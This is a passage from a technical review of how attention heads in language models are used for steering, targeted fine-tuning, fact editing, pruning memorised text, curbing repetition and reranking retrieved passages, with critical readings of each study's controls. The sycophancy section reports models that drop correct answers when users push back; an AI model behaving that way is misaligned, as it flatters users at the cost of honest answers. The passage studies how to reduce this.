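Heads can be used for steering without knowing how they copy. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) choose heads by the vocabulary they write. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. For a list of words on a topic, they measure how much of the variation in each head's output those words' directions can explain, and select the heads with the highest share.

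To make Mistral-7B less toxic, they collected offensive words from its responses, ranked the heads, and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, so that each head subtracted what it normally adds. They tested this on two collections of prompts that provoke toxic answers, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The table shows the number of toxic answers relative to the unmodified model. The logit lens is a simpler way to choose heads, based on the average logit each head gives to the listed words.

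| Heads reversed | Basile and colleagues, RTP | Logit lens, RTP | Random, RTP | Basile and colleagues, TET | Logit lens, TET | Random, TET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Reversing 32 heads, about 3 per cent of the total, cut toxic answers by 34 per cent on one collection and 51 per cent on the other. The control is good because the random heads came from the same layers and the figures are medians over ten draws. Offensive words that Basile and colleagues had not used to choose the heads also became rarer.

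Both of their measures, a toxicity classifier and a count of offensive words, would also improve if the model became less coherent. The toxicity experiment compares ways of choosing heads, but it doesn't compare the intervention with a request to avoid offensive language, so we can't tell whether the intervention was worth the effort. Their experiments on image captions are more reassuring about coherence. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, reversing the outputs of 16 heads removed nearly all colour words, so that "a pink sweater" became "a sweater", while the captions kept more than 80 per cent of their original quality score. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of words on the chosen topic by more than 60 per cent.

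### Beyond what an instruction can do

An instruction is easier to write than a steering vector, and it also works on models whose activations the user can't edit. Steering has to offer something more, and one possibility is combining parts of tasks. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and built vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first. They then calculated a vector for a task it did not come from:

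capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

The right answer is "Paris". The table compares this combined vector with ten examples in the prompt and with a function vector built from examples of the full task.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples (%) | Function vector (%) | Combined vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75 | 76 | 95 |
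| Name the company behind a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Give the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Give the plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Give the opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 |

The combined vector beat the examples on three of the eight tasks and nearly doubled the accuracy on capitals. It did worse on the other five, often much worse, and the method doesn't predict which tasks will combine well. GPT-J is an old model that does poorly on some of these tasks even with examples, and a recent model may do them well without help.

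Separate vectors also allow finer control. One can change the target language and reuse the rest, or strengthen an effect by multiplying the vector. In English-to-French and English-to-Swahili tests, Lasnier and colleagues got the best results with multipliers between 0.5 and 3, while larger ones could break the model.

Steering can also shorten prompts. Someone with five example translations can put them in every prompt, or average the heads' outputs once and leave the examples out of later prompts. This saves little if a one-line instruction works equally well, as it nearly always did for translation. It would save more with many examples of a task that is easy to demonstrate but hard to describe. But Lasnier and colleagues found that vectors built from many examples did slightly worse than those built from fewer, perhaps because a fixed number of vectors can hold only a limited amount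 of information. They tested steering on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues tested it on models with up to 70 billion, but mostly with single-word answers.

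## Changing the weights of a finished model

Anyone who uses a steering vector has to add it every time the model runs. Further training changes the model once, and people can then use it like any other. Knowing which heads copy could help people choose what to train on or which weights to train. So far, it has been more useful for choosing what to train on.

### Training against a weakened copy

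Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use retrieval heads to produce training examples. Their method, RetMask, has four steps:

1. Score every head with Wu and colleagues' needle test and select those above a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this selects 40 of 1,024 heads.
2. Make a copy of the model and set the output matrices of the selected heads to zero.
3. Give the model and the copy the same 294,000 or so requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and save both answers to each.
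4. Train the original model to prefer its own answers to the copy's.

The copy with its retrieval heads masked tends to lose track of details. Asked to introduce a firm called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it shortened the name to "Chengdu" and also shortened the address. A copy with other heads masked got the name and address right. The number of masked heads also matters. With more than 60 masked, Llama's score on mathematics problems collapsed, and the model would learn little about retrieval from incoherent answers.

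Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the loss changes when the probabilities change. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

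The model already gives the preferred answers, so it can't learn much by imitating them and has to learn from how they differ from the rejected ones. When Ma and Okazaki trained Llama on the preferred answers alone, its score on long texts fell from 46.40 to 37.34. RetMask needs no human ratings or long documents. The requests averaged 64 tokens and Llama's answers 495.

### How much of the gain comes from the heads

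HELMET is a benchmark of seven kinds of task with long inputs. The table shows Llama's scores at 128,000 tokens after DPO with different sources of rejected answers.

| Source of rejected answers | Average of seven tasks | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
| Llama's own answers that a judge model rated lower | 46.05 | 3.72 | 12.47 | 30.48 |
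| Copy with random heads masked | 47.04 | 3.88 | 10.79 | 34.10 |
| Copy with non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| A smaller Llama model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |
| Copy with retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |

RetMask gains 2.28 points. Masking random heads gains 0.64, so choosing the right heads accounts for 1.64 points, or 72 per cent of the gain. The share is 65 per cent when measured against masking non-retrieval heads, and only 50 per cent against the smaller model, which is the more practical comparison because it requires no knowledge of heads. Averaged over the five text lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share is 54 per cent against random heads, 60 against non-retrieval heads and 52 against the smaller model. At 32,000 tokens, RetMask and the smaller model tie at 53.48.

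The scores on individual tasks show more clearly what the retrieval heads contribute. With RetMask, summaries improved most, by 5.64 points, but they improved even more in both controls that masked other heads. Re-ranking improved by 4.43 points with RetMask and got worse in every control. Citing sources improved by 70 per cent, as the abstract reports, but only from 3.09 to 5.25 on a scale of 100, so a user would notice the change in re-ranking more.

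Ma and Okazaki trained each version only once, and they chose the threshold by comparing RetMask's scores on HELMET under a cheaper scoring rule. The controls then masked the same number of heads, so the comparison slightly favours RetMask. But a second experiment, with requests from another collection of conversations, gave much the same result, which makes a lucky training run an unlikely explanation for RetMask's advantage. Llama reached 48.83 with RetMask, and the best control reached 47.34.

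RetMask also compares well with LongReward, a DPO method in which another model rates the answers. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask scored 46.89 when its data was cut to the size of LongReward's, about 10,000 examples, and LongReward scored 46.71. At 64,000 tokens LongReward was slightly ahead (52.14 against 51.97). Most of RetMask's gain therefore depends on having far more data, but its examples take little compute to produce. Finding the heads took under two GPU hours and writing the answers took about 12 for Llama.

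Other abilities mostly survived. Llama's score on a coding test fell from 0.71 to 0.68, while its score on difficult science questions rose from 0.25 to 0.33. Ma and Okazaki do not attribute the rise to retrieval heads, since DPO alone might have caused it.

### Why some models gain less

With RetMask, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.89 points at 128,000 tokens, from 44.73 to 45.62. Masking random heads gave a slightly higher score, 45.86, but that figure is doubtful. A second table in the paper gives 45.37 for the same model, and the task scores in that table average about 44.9. Whichever is right, the smaller model (45.51) and the non-retrieval heads (45.48) did almost as well as RetMask, so there is no good evidence that the choice of heads mattered at this length. It seems to have mattered more on shorter texts, because the average gain over all five lengths was 0.74 points for RetMask and 0.16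 for non-retrieval heads.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama, a few heads have high retrieval scores, so the copy of the model without them gives clearly worse answers. In Qwen3, the ability is spread over more heads, and the remaining heads compensate for the missing ones, so the two answers in each pair are more alike and the model learns less from comparing them.

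This is plausible, but four models are very few for a correlation, and whether a model reasons before answering explains the results at least as well. The two models that gained least, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, both write out their reasoning first. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct shares its pretraining with the Think version but answers directly, and it gained 1.3 points on average up to 64,000 tokens, against 0.4 for the Think version. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the needle test may identify heads less accurately in a model that reasons first. Their measure of concentration isn't comparable for that model either, which leaves three points on the graph.

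Training changed the heads that RetMask targets. In Llama, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, while those of the other heads rose by 0.001. RetMask doesn't restrict training to the masked heads, but the rejected answers were enough to direct much of the change towards them.

An earlier method used the same kind of weakened copy to reduce unsupported statements. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, masked 100 retrieval heads and collected the resulting errors. They then trained Llama-2 on good and bad answers, each starting with a marker for its type. At run time they asked for a good answer and, as in DeCoRe, subtracted part of the prediction for a bad one.

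With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of statements that the documents supported rose from 72.98 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 80.03 after training with both kinds of answer, and to 82.35 with the subtraction. Errors from masked heads also worked better as training data than errors from swapping names or from asking a model to write an unfaithful answer. Huang and colleagues did not train on errors from randomly masked heads, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from the choice of heads or from masking in general. By one measure, answers to a set of questions from Reddit became less complete, covering 42.07 per cent of the expected claims, down from 47.85 after ordinary fine-tuning.

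### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

RetMask uses heads to decide what to train on. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper, casts doubt on a use that may seem even more natural, which is deciding which weights to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied how GPT-J stores facts such as the location of Paris. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations of a few feed-forward layers, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Then they used an editing method called ROME at different layers to replace the fact with a false one.

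Edits did not work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, although they should have if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success over 652 facts was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

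ROME's average scores were above 96 per cent at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, so there was room to improve the prediction, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute.

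The result concerns short factual statements and feed-forward layers, so finding attention heads may still help with training them. Research on retrieval raises a similar doubt, however. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) fine-tuned two models for long texts and found that masking the heads with the highest retrieval scores then hurt performance more than masking random ones, so these heads matter to the finished model. Yet *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) continued the pretraining of models with the four main attention matrices frozen, and their retrieval still improved substantially. Training those matrices as well added only 1.85 to 2.32 points, depending on the size of the heads. The frozen version could still adjust some scaling factors inside the heads, but most of the improvement did not require changing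 the attention matrices.

### Training only selected heads

Experiments that train some heads and freeze everything else support a milder conclusion than the one Hase and colleagues reached. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this on sycophancy, here a model's habit of apologising and changing a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They ranked heads by path patching between this challenge and a friendly version of it, then trained only the top 64 of Llama-2-13B's 1,600 heads. These heads are not known to copy, but the experiment has the controls that matter here.

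| What they trained | Stands by its answer (%) | Keeps correct answers (%) | Mathematics problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 18.89 | 33.89 |
| All weights | 61.55 | 84.06 | 25.32 |
| LoRA | 70.04 | 79.66 | 37.91 |
| 64 random heads, average of five sets | 60.11 | 74.05 | – |
| 64 selected heads | 71.92 | 86.72 | 35.48 |
| 64 selected heads, with LoRA | 86.33 | 86.21 | 36.92 |

Training the selected heads worked better than training all weights and did not reduce performance in mathematics. But training random heads produced more than four-fifths as much improvement on both measures of sycophancy. LoRA, which requires no search for heads, nearly matched the selected heads on the first measure and did better in mathematics. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer parameters, and a smaller part from choosing the right ones. Combining the search with LoRA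 made the model stand by its answers much more often than LoRA alone did (last row), which is the strongest evidence in favor of the search.

The ranking does identify heads that matter for the behaviour. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the procedure on a model with 576 heads. The model was sycophantic in 43 per cent of cases with the 32 selected heads disabled, compared with 59 per cent with 32 random heads disabled. But a head's importance for a behaviour does not measure how much it will help to train that head.

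Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rank heads by a direct measure of trainability. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For each head they calculate the gradient of the loss L with respect to its weights. If training takes very small steps along the gradient, the loss falls at this rate:

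−dL/dt = Σ ‖∇ₕL‖², summed over the heads h that are being trained

Updating the heads with the largest gradients gives the fastest progress at the start. The size of a head's gradient does not indicate whether the head copies, retrieves or does anything else recognisable.

Shi and colleagues trained half the heads of two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, following instructions, and coding. Averaged over these six cases, accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind rose from 46.6 per cent to the following:

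| What they trained | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of the heads, smallest gradients | 51.0 |
| Half of the heads, random | 54.2 |
| Half of the heads, largest gradients | 56.8 |
| All attention heads | 56.1 |
| All weights | 55.9 |

Random heads gave about three-quarters of the gain, much as in the sycophancy experiment. In mathematics with the smaller model, random heads did better than those with the largest gradients (38.6 against 36.7 per cent). The lead of about one point over training all weights is too small to rely on, since results for some methods varied by several points between runs. The practical advantage is that computers training the model together have fewer gradients to store and exchange.

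Choosing the right heads may matter more when less of the model is trained. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained two of the 16 heads in each block of a model that handles images and text. Training two chosen heads improved performance on new tasks more than training two random heads or all 16, although training all 16 preserved other knowledge marginally better. *LoFiT* (2024) changes even less. It first learns how much to rescale each head for a task, selects the heads that need the most rescaling, and then trains only a fixed vector to add to each selected head's output. These vectors are much like steering vectors, except that they are learned through training.

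Random heads may do so well partly because useful information is spread across many heads. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of models that control robots, found that even the 20 worst-ranked heads were enough to classify the task correctly 81.25 per cent of the time.

### Pruning heads to suppress memorised text

Companies that train language models may also want them to copy less, especially from private or copyrighted training data. In this kind of copying, the model reproduces text from memory that does not appear earlier in the prompt. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, gave models the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens of a memorised passage and counted how often the models reproduced the next 16, 32 or 50 exactly.

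They then removed heads that the model did not need for ordinary text. They gave each head a trainable on-off switch and penalised every active head and any rise in the loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They left the stored weights unchanged and set the outputs of the unneeded heads to zero, which has the same effect as erasing those heads' output matrices. The table gives results for passages of 32 tokens.

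| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Memorised passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, intact | 0 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Selected heads removed | 729 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random heads removed | 729 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B, intact | 0 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Selected heads removed | 396 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Random heads removed | 396 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B, intact | 0 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
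| Selected heads removed | 374 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Random heads removed | 374 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Selective pruning cut exact reproduction by 44 to 94 per cent across all models, lengths and versions. The smaller reductions came when Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. This led them to remove fewer heads, and a different set, but still reduced exact reproduction. They therefore conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads rather than confined to a narrow group.

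The conclusion is probably right, but the difference between the sets is weaker evidence for it when the sets are this large. In GPT-2 XL the two versions removed 729 and 558 of 1,200 heads, so they must have at least 87 in common, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 340. The shared heads could cause much of the effect. Random pruning avoids this problem, since many different sets suppress memorised text, but it damages the model so badly that we would expect it to fail at reciting anything. Disabling only the heads that one version removed and the other kept would be a better test.

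Exact reproduction is also easy to disrupt. If a pruned model chose the memorised token 95 per cent of the time at each step, independently, it would complete only 19 per cent of 32-token passages. It could still reveal most of a private document with a few words changed. Pruning did reduce the model's confidence more on memorised text than on other text. In Pythia-2.8B, the gap between the top two tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 logits on memorised text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. However, memorised text is unusually predictable to begin with, and the experiment did not include a comparison with equally predictable text that the model had not memorised.

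Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each version only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so we also do not know what else the model lost. A model without 61 per cent of its heads may predict Wikipedia well and still be much worse at following examples or finding a fact in a long prompt. They describe the method as a way to reduce reproduction at run time, not as unlearning, because the information may still be recoverable.

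### Repetition loops

Models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or phrase. Induction heads are a plausible cause, because each repetition gives them another match to copy. Hapax, which discouraged copying during pretraining, produced more fluent text than normal training but greatly reduced useful copying. Weakening the responsible heads in a finished model would be more convenient.

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed reducing repetition by weakening the heads that copy text. The first author withdrew the paper in December 2025, so its results are weak evidence. They selected the 2 per cent of heads with the largest effect on a copying task and divided those heads' outputs by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens the model has written. They call this regularisation, but it rescales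 the outputs at run time and involves no training. By token 500, it has cut the heads to 16 per cent of their normal strength, whether or not the model is repeating itself, so it could also prevent the model from quoting a source late in a long answer.

The reported results are inconsistent too. In one place, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could repeat a word the requested number of times, up to 512, but in another it produced only about 119 repetitions when asked for 512. Halving the heads' outputs throughout did not stop the loops, and this was the only version of the intervention that an engineer could build into the weights. The study did not include a control using randomly chosen heads.

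*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) included a comparison with random heads. Disabling induction heads when a loop began reduced repetition, but disabling random heads also reduced it to some extent. Disabling the top 3 per cent of induction heads reduced repetition sharply, and disabling more of them made it rise again.

Some loops may not involve induction heads. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second kind that appears very early in training, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. Weakening induction heads would probably not fix that kind, so an engineer would first have to find out which kind of loop the model is in.

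## Prompt design and the selection of context

Further training, pruning and steering all require access to a model's weights or activations, but most people can change only the prompt. Knowing about attention heads might help them see why one wording works better than another. It might also help engineers choose which documents to include in a prompt, or direct the model's attention to one part of it.

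### Why prompts for the same task differ

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same words can vary by a factor of four, depending on the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for an explanation in attention heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. They decoded each head's output at the last token of the prompt into words and kept the ten highest-scoring ones. A head counts as a lexical task head if, for at least 10 per cent of prompts, at least one of these words is on a list of terms that describe the task. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, decodes to "cities" for prompts about a country's capital and to "companies" for prompts about a product's maker.

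Researchers tested 13 models on 17 simple tasks, presenting each task both as an instruction ("The antonym of push is") and as a list of examples ("narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:"). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles. Few of them were also function vector heads, which seem to depend more on the style of prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* found mostly separate sets of function vector heads for instructions and examples.

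One matching word in a tenth of prompts is a lenient threshold, so the causal tests matter more than the overlap. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by a constant, and inserted them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't mention a task. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy on capitals by similar amounts, but outputs from prompts about currencies did not. Depending on the task, inserting the outputs recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance. They also repaired some failed prompts by inserting scaled-up averages from successful ones. The control was a related task rather than an equal number of random heads, so it shows that the heads' outputs are specific to the task, but not that other heads carry less information about it.

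Successful prompts activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than failed ones. Adding examples had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs.

Some failures came from examples that fit two tasks. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model named a country instead of the maker, Dodge, because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. After such examples, heads for the intended task were weaker and heads for the competing task were stronger. The effect was extreme in a task with pairs of numbers. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model picked the even number from a new pair 94 per cent of the time. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, it never did, but its answers were reasonable because "pick the first number" fits those examples equally well.

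These findings suggest naming the task, adding examples, and checking that no other task fits them all. This is good advice, but a careful reader could reach it without looking inside the model, and Yang and colleagues do not present it as a rule. The heads could contribute something new if their activity predicted which of several prompts would work best before anyone had labelled the answers. To be useful, this method would have to work better than trying each prompt on a few questions with known answers.

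### Ranking passages by attention

A search system usually works in two stages. A fast method such as BM25 collects perhaps 40 or 200 passages, and a slower reranker puts the best ones first. A language model can do the second job without writing anything. An earlier method, In-Context Reranking, puts all the passages in one prompt, followed by the question q, and measures how much attention each head h pays from the question to each passage d:

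score_h(q, d) = (1/|q|) Σ attention_h(t → u), summed over tokens t in q and u in d

The method adds up a passage's attention scores over all heads, then subtracts the scores the passage gets when the question is "N/A". This removes attention the passage would receive regardless of the question.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, added up the scores of only the 16 heads that attended most to the right passage on about a hundred sample questions. Only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' copying-based retrieval score. The table compares four ways of choosing heads. BEIR is a collection of search tests, scored from 0 to 100 by how near the top the relevant passages are ranked (nDCG@10). LongMemEval consists of questions about long chat histories,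 and recall is the percentage of relevant messages found.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval recall | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Original retrieval heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

This is one of the clearest cases where choosing the right heads helps with a practical task. Most of the improvement over the original retrieval heads came from the new score rather than from more realistic sample questions. Llama already reached 46.8 on BEIR when Zhang and colleagues applied their score to the old needle test.

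The benefit for the final answer is smaller. Llama-3.2-3B answered 28.1 per cent of LongMemEval questions correctly when it read the whole history and 48.6 per cent when it read the ten messages that the heads ranked highest. But it answered 44.9 per cent correctly with the ten messages that BM25 ranked highest, so most of the improvement came from sensibly shortening the prompt and did not require the heads. On claims about books, the same model did slightly worse with the five selected chapters than with the whole book (24.4 against 25.2 per cent).

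A head can attend strongly to the right passage and almost as strongly to a wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score heads by how well they separate the right passage d⁺ from the misleading ones d⁻:

S(h) = exp(s_h(d⁺)/t) / [exp(s_h(d⁺)/t) + Σ exp(s_h(d⁻)/t)]

Here s_h is the attention score defined earlier, and t controls how much small differences count. Suppose one head gives the right passage a score of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.28, while another head gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused method ranks the first head higher. With t at 0.1, the heads' contrastive scores are 0.55 and 0.71, so the contrastive method ranks the second head higher.

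Tran and colleagues used eight heads chosen in this way and improved on query-focused heads by 0.8 to 3.8 points on BEIR in four models. Choosing the heads with samples from medicine, finance or fact-checking gave at least six of the same eight each time and changed the average result by at most 0.3 points. Knowing that the heads sit mostly in the middle layers also makes it possible to skip the later ones. Leaving out the last half of the layers cut memory by about 40 per cent and time by about 20 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

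### Comparison with ordinary rerankers

Tran and colleagues compared their method with MonoT5 and MXBAI, which are trained to rerank, and with RankGPT, which prompts a chat model to write out the ranking. The table gives averages over six BEIR datasets.

| Reranker | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None (first-stage order) | 42.8 |
| Contrastive heads, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 |
| Contrastive heads, Qwen3-4B | 45.8 |
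| MonoT5, 3 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| MXBAI, either version | 44.2 |
| RankGPT with GPT-3.5 | 41.7 |
| RankGPT with GPT-4 | 46.0 |

The heads slightly outperform trained rerankers, and with Qwen they nearly match GPT-4, which has to write out its ranking. Zhang and colleagues found similar results with Llama-3.1-8B, whose query-focused heads scored 49.7 on their version of BEIR, compared with 48.0 for a small trained reranker based on MiniLM. The query-focused heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored only 44.2, so the result depends heavily on the model.

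A better first-stage search leaves less for re-ranking to improve. When Tran and colleagues used a more recent search model for the first stage, its ranking scored 55.4 across all of BEIR. Re-ranking with contrastive heads in Llama raised the score to 56.0, while query-focused heads lowered it to 54.9.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In one BEIR dataset, the task is to find duplicates of a given question. Reranking with contrastive heads in Llama scored 82.3 with a general instruction, below the 86.7 of the first-stage ranking. An instruction to find questions with the same meaning raised the score to 87.3, slightly above the first-stage ranking.

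### Pruning the context of a search agent

A search agent is a language model that searches, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. The results pile up in its prompt, and the model has to process them at every step. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *QRAE*, use a few heads to decide which results to keep. They find the heads with 100 sample questions, by measuring how much attention goes from the last token of the question to the answer in the retrieved text. They keep only two heads for DeepDiver-7B, their main model. During a search the method works like this:

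1. New results go into a store outside the prompt. Once the store holds as many results as one search returns (five or ten), the model reads a batch of that size twice, with and without the question.
2. For each head, the method subtracts the attention without the question from the attention with it, and keeps only the increases.
3. It scores each result by how widely the increases are spread over its tokens. If p is the share of the increase that falls on each token, the score is the entropy of p divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens, averaged over the heads.
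4. Results with the best average scores enter the prompt permanently, up to half a batch at a time (rounded up). The others stay in the store, and the model may score them again after later searches.

If the increase is spread evenly over 10 tokens of a 100-token result, the score is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. If it all falls on one token, the score is 0. Tan and colleagues reason that a useful passage usually contains several relevant words, such as a name, a date and a relation, while a chance match contains one.

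The table shows the percentage of questions DeepDiver-7B answered correctly, followed by the number of tokens it processed per question, in thousands. The reranker is a trained 0.6-billion-parameter model that keeps the best half of each search's results.

| Test | No pruning | Reranker | Query-focused heads | QRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 13.8 / 177 | 14.7 / 148 | 11.6 / 149 | 17.2 / 54 |
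| XBench-DeepSearch | 38.0 / 319 | 41.0 / 227 | 35.0 / 303 | 44.0 / 117 |
| FRAMES | 40.9 / 140 | 43.1 / 102 | 37.3 / 124 | 42.8 / 94 |
| SimpleQA | 79.6 / 74 | 77.6 / 60 | 78.2 / 65 | 82.2 / 45 |

QRAE has the best success rate on three of the four tests and uses the fewest tokens on all of them. But the reranker permanently discards half of each search's results, while QRAE can return to them. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of QRAE that considers only the latest results and discards the rest. It scored 14.9 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and 41.0 on XBench-DeepSearch, almost the same as the reranker. It used 129,000 and 225,000 tokens respectively. Most of QRAE's advantage over the reranker therefore seems to come from the store of postponed results, which would work with any scoring method. Tan and colleagues did not test the reranker with such a store.

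With larger models, QRAE reduced token use but barely changed accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 53.0 per cent with QRAE and 53.2 per cent without it, and used 27 per cent fewer tokens with QRAE. A model with 92 billion parameters scored 55.3 per cent with QRAE and 54.9 per cent without it, and used 39 per cent fewer input tokens with QRAE.

The choice of heads affects the scoring. Given five results from BrowseComp-Plus, QRAE's two chosen heads ranked a useful result above a useless one 83.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 45.7 per cent for two random heads, about the same as guessing, and 68.3 per cent for two query-focused heads. The comparison with query-focused heads favours QRAE, because Zhang and colleagues intended those heads for a different score and used 16 of them rather than two.

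To test whether the model itself uses these heads to find evidence, Tan and colleagues added a number β to the heads' attention scores for every token of a result that annotators had marked as evidence. This multiplies the weight of those tokens by e^β relative to all others. Success stayed at 11 per cent when β was 2, then rose to 15 per cent at 4 and 19 per cent at 6, where e^β is about 400. Strengthening attention only while the model read the prompt worked as well as also strengthening it while the model wrote the answer.

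Raising success from 11 to 19 per cent is a large relative gain, but the test relied on knowing which result contained the evidence. An engineer who knew that could delete the other results. Tan and colleagues also do not report strengthening random heads in the same way, so the gain might not depend on these particular heads. The similar experiment in *LongGuard* included that control.

### Directing attention to marked text

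Sometimes the user knows which part of a prompt matters most, such as an instruction that the model repeatedly fails to follow. PASTA, the method of *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), lets the user mark that part and strengthens attention to it in selected heads. It multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by a small number α, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. If a marked sentence has 10 per cent of a head's attention and α is 0.01, its share rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 92 per cent. Tan and colleagues' strengthening test is the same operation with α equal to e^−β.

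PASTA selects heads by trial and error. It steers each head separately on small training sets from several tasks, ranks the heads by the model's performance on each task, and keeps those near the top of every ranking. According to *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024), steering the selected heads worked better in the original experiments than steering all heads, single heads or whole layers. The method doesn't require knowing whether a head copies, retrieves or does something else.

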